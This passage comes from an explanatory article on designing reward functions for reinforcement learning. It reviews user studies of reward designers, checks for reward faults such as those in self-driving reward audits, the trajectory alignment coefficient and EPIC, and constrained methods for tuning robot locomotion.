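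The researchers chose each of the reward's four numbers, one per combination of hunger and thirst, from nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded rewards that obviously favoured drinking forever, which left 5,196. For each remaining reward, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They then ranked the rewards by the total number of training steps on which agents were fed.

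They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they reverse every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that train neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Training one of these agents took 3 to 11 minutes. Training ten agents for each of the 5,196 rewards would have taken at least 108 days of computing per algorithm, so they used only 107 rewards.

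| Number of rewards | Setups compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
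| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, the two setups rank roughly 54 per cent of reward pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Knowing that one reward beat another at a discount factor of 0.99 therefore barely helped to predict which would win at 0.8.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. If many rewards perform about equally well, ten runs of each will not put them in a stable order. The ranking also counts food eaten during training, so it favours rewards that produce fast learning as well as those that produce a good final policy.

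But noise cannot explain the largest differences, which persisted when the researchers repeated those tests. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 new trials, agents trained on it were fed for an average of about 6 steps in 200 with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 47 with 0.8. Another reward worked with DDQN but not with A2C. In the first ten trials, DDQN agents were fed for a total of 232,055 steps and A2C agents for 107. In 30 new trials, the totals were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was still large, though the first trials had exaggerated it.

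When engineers tune a benchmark's reward for one algorithm, it becomes harder to compare algorithms fairly. A rival may score badly because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward, one that specifies the task and one that engineers can tune to help a particular algorithm learn.

The same problem occurred with a humanoid in *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a faster training algorithm of the same name and tried it on a walking reward that earlier engineers had probably tuned for PPO. With that reward, PPO produced a natural gait, but FastTD3 made the robot jerk its arms so abruptly that the policy was unusable. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but with the revised reward PPO learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly.

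Switching to a faster algorithm can therefore require another period of tuning, but it does not always. In their later study of 15-minute training, Seo and colleagues used nearly the same reward, with fewer than ten terms, for two robots and three algorithms, including PPO.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people from four US research universities design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All had taken an in-depth class in reinforcement learning or used it in research. In a one-hour session, each person talked aloud while choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings, then submitted the combination they thought best. The designers of the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 people struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one.

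Participants did not need to shape their rewards, because every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. Even so, 97 per cent of them did. They tried about four different rewards on average.

The researchers checked whether each reward encoded the task by directly calculating a near-optimal policy for that reward. The reward passed if this policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the task metric did. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 (53 per cent) failed to encode the task in at least some layouts.

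A participant could easily miss this fault because the layout changed at random each time they trained a new agent. Someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners. Engineers who test a robot on only a few kinds of ground also risk missing faults.

The researchers then looked for overfitting among the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. For 15 of them (68 per cent), a reward they had tried and abandoned did better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person abandoned a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 steps in each 200-step run and submitted one that kept them fed for 0.2 steps.

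The 68 per cent figure is less certain than the 53 per cent. The researchers did not test the rewards with the algorithms and settings participants chose, so some of the 15 may have picked a worse reward without fitting it to any particular setup. The threshold was also low, because an abandoned reward counted as better if it kept the agent fed for just 4 more steps per run.

### Rating each state when rewards add up

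Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was. One reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This led to the following reward:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
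| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, so the agent never eats. These ratings still look sensible, because a thirsty agent cannot eat.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid. With a 10 per cent chance of thirst at each step, an agent that reaches the food can eat for about nine steps on average before it has to go back. If it does not become thirsty on the way there, the round trip earns about

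9 × 0.3 + 9 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 2.7

over 27 steps. Staying at the water for 27 steps earns 8.1. The comparison is generous to the trip, because 61 per cent of the time the agent would become thirsty before it reached the food.

The problem is the size of the gaps between the four reward values. Compared with staying at the water, each step of eating gains 0.7, but each thirsty step on the way back loses 1.3. Subtracting 0.3 from all four values would not help, because every run lasts 200 steps and every policy would lose the same amount. Under the task metric, the trip earns 9 and staying at the water earns 0.

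People who rate states judge single moments, but training adds the ratings up, so the time the agent spends in each state also matters. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned this. One of them warned that an agent given a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function that participant submitted gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

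The study is limited to one toy task and one-hour sessions, and all but one of the participants were students. Experienced engineers with weeks to spend might catch these errors, but they would also face a harder problem, with perhaps twenty weights to set and no way to calculate the best policy as a check. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often industrial rewards are wrong. The study still shows that people trained in reinforcement learning can misjudge how rewards accumulate, even with only four numbers to choose.

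### Evidence from larger tasks

People with more training had similar trouble in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task described earlier. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with a master's degree or doctorate to set the eight weights of the task's reward. They watched pairs of recorded landings and saw which one an expert preferred. After every change to the weights, they could check whether their reward gave the preferred landing a higher return.

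Five participants had only this information, and they adjusted the weights about 50 times on average. Agents later trained on four of the five final rewards never landed on the pad, while those trained on the fifth succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The participant who designed the successful reward had made 86 adjustments, but another made 79 and still submitted a reward that gave 20 points for crashing.

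One reasonable-looking reward that failed gave 10 for a safe landing and −10 for a crash, and deducted 0.1 for every step on which an engine fired. Firing one engine for 100 steps would cancel the reward for landing, so this may be another case of misjudging how per-step amounts add up. Someone in the study's other group, who also saw a score for overall agreement with the expert, chose the same weights for landing, crashing, leg contact and distance but did not penalise the engines. Agents trained on that reward landed on the pad every time. The two rewards also had different weights for speed and tilt, so the engine penalty may not be the only cause of the failure.

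Participants did not train any policies during these sessions, so the study doesn't cover complete tuning rounds. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) covers them for a racing game, with a human expert who saw the results after each round of training and chose new weights. Speed and run length varied considerably from round to round, and large weight changes sometimes made performance worse.

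Published figures on reward tuning for physical robots are scarce. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, suspect that many successes with legged robots involved extensive trial and error that is "often not described in the papers". They wrote five rewards to teach a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up. The rewards used different formulas to score the robot's pose, some at every step and others only at the end. None of the resulting policies reached the target pose. The researchers do not claim that no reward would work, and they had less reason to keep tuning because they were presenting an alternative to rewards.

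Ma and colleagues write that experts spent "countless hours" on rewards for the Gran Turismo agent, but they give no number. Researchers have timed designers in controlled studies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) found that people took longer when their reward had to cover more environments (three, five, seven or nine). For *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), three expert programmers recorded how long they spent on different ways of speeding up learning, including reward shaping. Neither study followed an engineering team through a real project, so there is still no good estimate of how many hours or runs it typically takes to tune a robot's reward.

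## Checking a reward function without training on it

An engineer can find many faults in a reward function by describing two trajectories, adding up the reward each would earn and seeing whether the better one scores higher. The check takes minutes. Because it doesn't depend on a learning algorithm, it also avoids the overfitting that comes from judging a reward by the policies it produces.

### Eight checks and 19 driving papers

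*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a reason to look further.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, and nobody has shown that it is harmless | Fault |
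| Preference ordering | The reward ranks two trajectories in the opposite order from people | Fault |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse | Fault |
| Loopholes | A trained policy misbehaves, and the reward encourages it | Fault |
| Missing outcomes | The reward omits something people care about, such as passenger comfort | Warning |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty | Warning |
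| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward to make their agent perform better | Warning |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits details such as the discount factor or the rule that ends a run | Warning |

The loophole check does require a trained policy, because it starts from misbehaviour an engineer has observed. The engineer then imagines the same run without the misbehaviour and compares the two returns.

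Knox and colleagues consider trial and error acceptable in two cases. Engineers can tune a shaping term that they keep separate from the task reward, and they can revise the task reward if watching a policy changes their understanding of the task.

The researchers reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. Thirteen of the 19 clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Examples include rewards for overtaking and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane. Overtaking and staying centred often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

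A penalty for fuel use could also discourage a useful manoeuvre, such as accelerating out of danger. But fuel is a real cost, and with correct weights, using more of it to avoid a crash is the right trade-off. Lane position matters only as a means to safe driving, so a policy should not gain lane reward at the expense of more crashes.

Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, for instance because it was potential-based. Eight author teams described how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and ending rules.

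### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

The preference check works best on two trajectories whose ranking nobody disputes. Knox gives an example in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* in which a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes earns 3, while a parked car earns 0, so the reward function ranks the crash above staying parked.

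Knox and colleagues ran this comparison on the published rewards, using a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which the researchers say should not be held to real-world safety standards.

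The table gives estimated returns for five of the nine. They rest on assumptions about speed and route length.

| Simulated task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Driving through a town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Navigating a roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Planning manoeuvres in a town | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |

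(For the crowd task, the paper prints a crash return of −516. The reward formula gives −2,342, which also matches the paper's later results.)

Only the intersection and crowd rewards rank the parked car above the crash. The reward for driving through a town gives 1 for every metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so half a kilometre of driving easily makes up for a crash. In the manoeuvre-planning task, the main problem is that a parked car loses reward throughout the run for being below the desired speed, and loses more when time runs out.

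Engineers can do the same for a walking robot, with a fall in place of the crash. In the earlier example of a robot that can walk, shuffle or stand, the reward without a survival bonus gave 36 for walking and then falling, and 0 for standing still. If a fall would break the robot, engineers can see from those two scores, before any training, that the reward favors the worse outcome.

### How much risk a reward accepts

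A reward can rank the outcomes correctly and still favour too much risk. Suppose a car earns 100 for arriving safely, loses 200 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. If it arrives with probability p, the average return from setting out is

100p − 200(1 − p)

This equals 0, the return from staying parked, when p is 2/3. The reward therefore favours driving until one trip in three ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues call this value of p the indifference point. For any three returns,

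p = (parked − crash) / (arrival − crash)

To compare a reward with human drivers, they convert the indifference point into distance per crash. In this example, the car completes two trips for each crash and drives half of the trip on which it crashes, for a total of 2.5 trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km long, the indifference point is one crash every 25 km.

For the intersection reward, p is 9.1/10.9, or 0.83, so the acceptable crash rate is about one in six crossings, or one crash every 0.11 km at about 20 metres per crossing. For the crowd reward, the acceptable rate is about one crash in 26 trips, or one every 1.02 km.

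Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. Even under the crowd reward, the stricter of the two, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. This implies that such a driver travels about 2,000 km per crash. They assumed that alcohol multiplies the crash risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would travel roughly 75,000 km per crash.

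These ratios probably overstate the gap. The simulated routes contain little except intersections, curves and crowds, where crashes are more likely per kilometre than on an open road, and police records leave out many minor collisions. Even so, a crash on one crossing in six would be unacceptable.

Raising the crash penalty enough to fix this can make learning harder. The town reward gives 1 per metre, and its crash penalty would have to be about 2 million to require even the drunk teenager's level of safety on 1 km trips. A beginner policy that crashes often would do best by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves. However, habits learned while the penalty is small may persist, as with other weights that grow during training.

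The training software can also shrink a large penalty. Knox warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. With limits of −1 and 1, a crash penalty of 1,000,000 becomes −1, while a reward of 1 for arriving stays the same. If a parked car earns 0, a car that crashes on half its trips and arrives on the other half earns the same average reward as one that stays parked.

The returns in the table leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, the penalty for a crash 30 seconds away shrinks to 5 per cent of its written value. Engineers can repeat the calculation with their own discount factor to see which behaviour training will favour.

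### The trajectory alignment coefficient

One wrongly ranked pair reveals a fault, but an engineer choosing between two imperfect rewards also needs to know which is closer to what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person says which trajectory is better in each of N pairs. The engineer then calculates the returns and counts the pairs, P, in which the preferred trajectory has the higher return. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

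(2P − N) / N

If the reward agrees with the person on 8 pairs out of 10, the coefficient is (16 − 10)/10 = 0.6. It is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement on half the pairs and −1 for complete disagreement.

The full definition is a version of Kendall's tau, the measure that Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards, and it allows for ties:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

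Here Q is the number of disagreements, X the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y the number tied only by the person. With 7 agreements, 1 disagreement and 2 pairs tied only by the reward, the coefficient is 6/√80, or about 0.67.

A person checking a reward function can also compare gambles. Suppose a reward gives 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives 90 per cent of the time and crashes 10 per cent of the time has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and this policy form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches theirs on five. Subtracting the one mismatch from the five matches and dividing by six gives a coefficient of 0.67.

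In this example, the single disagreement is about whether to risk a crash, but that pair counts no more than any other. With 100 pairs, a reward could get only that pair wrong and still score 0.98. Engineers therefore need to check which pairs the reward gets wrong, as well as the score.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping if both trajectories in each pair start from the same state. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return, so it can reverse the ranking of two trajectories that start in different states.

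The result also depends on which trajectories people compare. The check needs a source of trajectories, such as partly trained agents or human demonstrations, and Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set. For Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water task described earlier, they used four poor, four middling and four good runs from partly trained agents. They calculated the coefficient for 54 rewards, using the task metric in place of a person's judgements. Scores based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and the correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories. A robot with many more ways to move and fail would probably need a larger set.

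### Does the coefficient help people choose and tune rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in two small studies, each with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners.

In the 2025 study, participants chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They first studied a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's, but the researchers had generated it from the task metric. Every participant worked under three conditions: seeing only the rewards, seeing the rewards with their coefficients, and seeing the rewards and coefficients with a chart of how each reward ranked the trajectories. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than agents trained on the other.

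In the 2026 Lunar Lander study described earlier, participants set the weights themselves. Six of the 11 saw the coefficient as well as the returns. Success was the share of test runs in which trained agents landed on the pad. Both studies measured workload with a standard questionnaire, on which lower scores mean less effort and frustration.

| Study | Information shown | People | Success | Workload |
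|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, choosing | Rewards only | 11 | 65% | 3.19 |
| 2025, choosing | Rewards and coefficient | 11 | 93% | 1.96 |
| 2025, choosing | Rewards, coefficient and chart | 11 | 95% | 1.83 |
| 2026, tuning | Returns only | 5 | 20% | 4.07 |
| 2026, tuning | Returns and coefficient | 6 | 63% | 2.81 |

All the differences in success and workload between people with and without the coefficient were statistically significant. In the 2025 study, people also chose faster when they saw it, taking about 330 seconds on average compared with 660 without it, but this difference was not significant. These times exclude the work of ranking the trajectories.

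In 11 of the 12 pairs in that study, one reward kept agents fed for an average of 30 to 52 steps per run and the other for fewer than 2, so the choices should have been easy. More than half the participants still did no better than guessing when they saw only the rewards. The results suggest that the coefficient helps people reject a very bad reward, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps people choose between two good ones.

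The 2026 result is closer to real tuning but comes from fewer people. The 20 per cent success rate without the coefficient came entirely from one participant. People who saw the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning was still laborious, and then trained rewards automatically to raise the coefficient.

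### Comparing two formulas directly

An engineer who already has a trusted reward can use EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to check whether another formula describes the same task. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) developed EPIC for learned rewards in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, but it also works on hand-written ones.

Training a policy on a reward function and watching the result can make a correct reward look bad, if the algorithm fails to learn from it, or a wrong reward look good, if the test never exposes the error. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The robot still goes to A, so the reward appears correct. If something later blocks the way to A, the robot goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

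EPIC works in two steps. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. If a designer raises the potential of state s by 1, every reward for leaving s falls by 1, and so does the average reward for leaving s. Subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms cancel changes to the potential of s′ and any constant added to all rewards.

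The second step calculates the correlation ρ (rho) between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, where a transition is a state, an action and the next state. The EPIC distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.5 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they are exact opposites. In the earlier corridor example, doubling the goal reward or adding a potential would give a distance of 0 from the original. Adding the one-way bonus would give a nonzero distance, because it changes which behaviour is best. An engineer could use the distance to check whether an edit meant only to speed up learning has also changed the task.

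EPIC can miss the effect of a survival bonus. Its first step removes constants, which is correct if every run has the same length. But Knox points out that a constant can change the best policy when runs can end early. The bonus did this for the robot that could walk, shuffle or stand. If the engineer compares the formulas with and without the bonus only over steps before a fall, the EPIC distance between them is 0. The comparison also has to include the state after the fall, where the bonus stops.

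The choice of transitions causes other difficulties. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a grid of 100 cells with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that can move only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages include jumps between distant cells, and if the engineer has only recorded data, the rewards for those jumps may be unknown. A hand-written formula usually gives a reward for any jump, but that reward may be meaningless if no robot could make the movement. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a similar problem for learned rewards, which are unreliable outside their training data. It proposes a method that uses more realistic transitions, and Nyanhongo and colleagues propose another that works better when data are sparse.

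Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return the designer can lose by training on one reward instead of the other. The limit grows with a constant K, which depends on how well the transitions chosen for the comparison cover the ones the best policies make. For a grid with 100 states and four actions, spreading the comparison evenly over all transitions guarantees only that K is at most 40,000, so the limit may be too loose to be useful. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, which means roughly that a small distance can still come with a large loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. Its own measures have stronger guarantees but need estimates of future reward, which take much more computation.

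For most engineers, the main obstacle to using EPIC is that it needs a trusted reference reward, which they don't have for a new robot.

### Faults that these checks miss

All these comparisons depend on someone choosing the right cases. In the earlier example of a robot that learned to hop, jumping with both legs also scored higher than walking. An engineer could have found that fault before training, but only by thinking to test jumping. Training tries far more behaviours than a person can list. Engineers can at least save each exploit they discover and recalculate its return whenever they edit the reward.

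People's judgements can also be wrong, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead if stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants. Some errors are likely when people judge from video. The raters who watched a robot arm scratch a patient's itch often could not see how hard it was pressing, so they might have preferred a run that would have hurt the patient. A reward function that ranked the runs the same way would have scored well despite this error.

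The checks also don't establish whether a policy can learn from the reward. A reward for success alone ranks successes above failures, but, as explained earlier, a beginner policy may learn nothing from it. In the Lunar Lander study, the researchers trained agents on all 11 final rewards, which allows a rough test of how well the coefficient predicts training outcomes.

| Coefficient | Number of rewards | Landings on the pad |
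|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.42 | 3 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.61 to 0.73 | 5 | 0%, 0%, 17%, 99%, 100% |
| 0.75 to 0.81 | 3 | 60%, 99%, 100% |

A low coefficient reliably predicted failure in this small sample, but a middling one predicted almost nothing. Of the two similar rewards described earlier, the one that penalised engine use had a coefficient of 0.68 and failed, while the other had a coefficient of 0.62 and always succeeded.

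Another participant's reward function gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It scored 0.73, but agents trained on it reached the pad in only 17 per cent of runs. They may have struggled to learn from such a rare reward, or may have landed safely elsewhere, since the reward had no term for distance to the pad. The engineer can't tell which from the coefficient, and would still have to train a policy and watch where it lands.

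## Ways to need fewer hand-set weights

An engineer who can check a reward without training still has to choose its weights. Some engineers reduce the number of weights by dropping terms, replacing penalties with limits, or having the robot copy a recorded movement. The specification stays readable in each case, but some decisions move outside the reward formula.

### A humanoid reward with fewer than ten terms

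Seo and colleagues, who trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes, note that rewards for such robots often have more than 20 terms. They added a term only if they found it necessary, and ended up with this list:

- rewards for matching the requested walking and turning velocity
- a reward for lifting the swinging foot to a target height
- a penalty for straying far from a default pose
- penalties for feet that cross or point in different directions
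- a bonus for every step without a fall
- penalties for tilting the torso
- a penalty for abrupt changes in action

Other parts of the training setup partly replace the missing reward terms. For example, a run ends as soon as anything other than a foot touches the ground, which replaces a penalty for such contact. How strongly this deters contact depends on the discount factor. When a run ends, a robot that had been earning a steady reward loses about 33 steps' worth of reward if γ = 0.97, the value the researchers chose for walking, and 100 steps' worth if γ = 0.99.

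The researchers encouraged an even gait with symmetry augmentation, which adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data. This removes the need for a symmetry term and its weight, and it sped up learning. Like the teams mentioned earlier, they increased the penalties during training, here as runs grew longer. They also set the requested velocity to zero 20 per cent of the time so the robot would learn to stand instead of walking on the spot.

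Some of the design work has therefore moved elsewhere, but some has probably disappeared, since nearly the same list of reward terms worked for two robots and three algorithms. It is hard to say how many rounds of tuning the shorter list saved, because the published comparisons vary the learning algorithm's settings, not the reward terms.

An engineer can read the list quickly and still split a return into its components. But the list has no term for energy, slipping or hard landings, so a policy can waste power or stamp its feet without a direct penalty. The default-pose penalty offers some protection against faults like the twisted waist that Bora found, because it generally discourages extreme joint angles.

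### Replacing a weight with a limit

A weight of 0.005 on power consumption tells an engineer little about how much power the robot will use. A limit of 200 watts does. In constrained reinforcement learning, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect such limits:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J is the expected return, C is the expected amount of the limited quantity, and d is the limit.

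An invented example shows why limits transfer between robots more easily than weights. Two robots earn reward equal to their speed v in metres per second. Robot A uses 50v² watts and robot B uses 100v² watts.

| Rule | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.005 per watt | 2 m/s, 200 W | 1 m/s, 100 W |
| Limit of 200 W | 2 m/s, 200 W | 1.41 m/s, 200 W |

The weight that suits robot A makes robot B walk more slowly than its power supply requires.

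Most learning algorithms still need a single number to maximise, so many constrained methods turn the limit back into a weight and adjust it automatically. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, describe the common Lagrangian version:

L = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The weight λ (lambda) is called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ itself:

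λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

where η (eta) is a step size. If robot B starts with λ = 0.002, its best speed is 2.5 m/s, which uses 625 watts. That is 425 watts over the limit, so λ rises and the robot slows down. The process settles at 200 watts, with λ at about 0.0035. For robot A it would settle at 0.005.

Robot B's final multiplier of 0.0035 means that it would gain about 0.0035 m/s for each extra watt the limit allowed. A multiplier of zero would mean that the limit was not slowing the robot.

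Huang and colleagues used this method to limit the energy use of BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid. A policy trained with ordinary energy penalties used about 2.3 times as much energy as theirs, and a conventional controller that plans ahead with a physics model used about six times as much. The researchers still had to adjust the energy limit in steps to find a good value, but it was a single number with a physical meaning.

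In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues avoid choosing an energy limit. They train a second policy for speed alone, and train the main policy to minimise energy while matching the second policy's performance. In simulation, their four-legged robot reached 2.86 m/s, compared with 2.12 m/s under standard training without an energy penalty and 1.37 to 1.64 m/s with eight fixed energy-penalty weights. They suggest that adjusting the energy weight during training helped the robot find a faster gait. They still needed a survival bonus to stop the robot from ending runs early.

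### Eleven constraints and three rewards

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, replaced most of a walking reward with constraints. They kept three reward terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions, and added 11 constraints. Some of these limit how often something happens. For example, joint torques may leave their permitted range, which software can read from the robot's description file, at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Others limit an average, such as how fast the feet slide along the ground.

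The researchers used a barrier instead of a multiplier. It adds log(d − C)/t to the objective for each constraint. This term falls steeply as C approaches the limit d and is almost flat far from it, and the constant t sets how sharply it falls. The researchers considered multipliers unstable and sensitive to their starting values. However, Huang and colleagues tested four constrained methods, including a barrier, and got the lowest energy use with a multiplier, so engineers still have to choose an algorithm.

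Kim and colleagues trained controllers for seven robots weighing between 11 and 135 kg, six of them four-legged and one humanoid. They used three reward weights and changed only the torque weight from robot to robot, but they also had to adjust several limits, such as how high small robots lift their feet. For the humanoid, Atlas, they set the permitted hip angles after watching online videos of it walking.

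They also tuned a conventional 12-term reward for one robot, Raibo, and applied both this reward and the constrained version to Anymal C, which weighs twice as much. They changed no reward weights apart from an automatic correction for mass. The constrained version still worked, but the robot trained with the 12-term reward followed commands badly and held its legs far from their normal position. The reward components had different sizes on the heavier robot, so the old weights no longer balanced them.

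On Raibo itself, the 12-term reward gave a lower tracking error than the constrained version (0.36 compared with 0.50). The constrained version reached 0.37 only after the researchers changed its tracking-reward formula and chose new weights.

An appendix records each round of a small tuning exercise in which a simulated robot had to trot without slipping or touching the ground with its body. Tuning with penalties took nine rounds. The researchers raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 to 10,000 before the contact stopped. A weight of 10,000 on slipping then hurt the robot's speed, so they went back to 1,000. Tuning with constraints took three rounds, one for each limit, and the final robot scored slightly better on speed, slipping and gait. This was a single exercise run by the developers of the constrained method, and a better first guess than 1 would have saved several of the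 nine rounds.

Limits can be hard to choose when no hardware specification supplies them. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) chose them by measuring joint accelerations under an ordinary walking policy. They set the leg limits near the policy's normal range, at up to 600 radians per second squared, and the arm limits near the low end, at 20. The same limits worked on five kinds of real terrain, and the arm commands changed 2.5 times less from step to step than under smoothness penalties. But the method needs a working policy to measure, and the reward still has at least eight weighted terms.

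Constraints are easy to read because each is a statement about the robot that an engineer can check against sensor data. Kim and colleagues' network also makes a separate forecast for each constraint, much like the component forecasts described earlier.

Policies can still exploit the way a constraint is written. If the average sliding speed must stay below 0.2 m/s, a foot that stays still for nine time steps and slides at 1.5 m/s on the tenth passes with an average of 0.15 m/s. Constraints can also leave out something important, as rewards can.

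### Weights that change at every step

A multiplier may need many updates to reach a useful value, and the robot can break its limits in the meantime. That may be acceptable in simulation, but a heavy robot that learns in the real world could damage itself. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) presents ROGER, which recalculates the weights at every time step based on how close the robot is to its limits.

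For each penalised quantity, such as sideways tilt, ROGER takes a cautious estimate x from recent runs, divides it by the limit τ (tau) and squares the result. As long as these squares add up to less than 1, the weights are

penalty weight = (x/τ)²

speed weight = 1 − sum of the penalty weights

Suppose the limit on both sideways and forward tilt is 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. With a sideways tilt of 0.1 and no forward tilt, speed has a weight of 0.75 and sideways tilt has 0.25. With a sideways tilt of 0.16 and a forward tilt of 0.12, the penalty weights are 0.64 and 0.36. Speed then has no weight, so the robot learns only to level itself, although neither tilt has reached its limit. If the squares of each tilt divided by its limit add up to more than 1, ROGER keeps the speed weight at zero and scales the penalty weights to sum to 1.

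The researchers tested ROGER on a simulated 60 kg four-legged robot with these limits. They chose the settings of the competing methods by grid search.

| Method | Final speed | Tilt during training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward alone | 0.6 m/s | More than 30 degrees |
| Fixed penalties | About 0.3 m/s | Over the limit in 3 of 25,000 steps |
| CRPO, which ignores speed whenever a penalty is too high | About 0.3 m/s | Never over the limit in 25,000 steps |
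| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | Over the limit in 1 of 50,000 steps |

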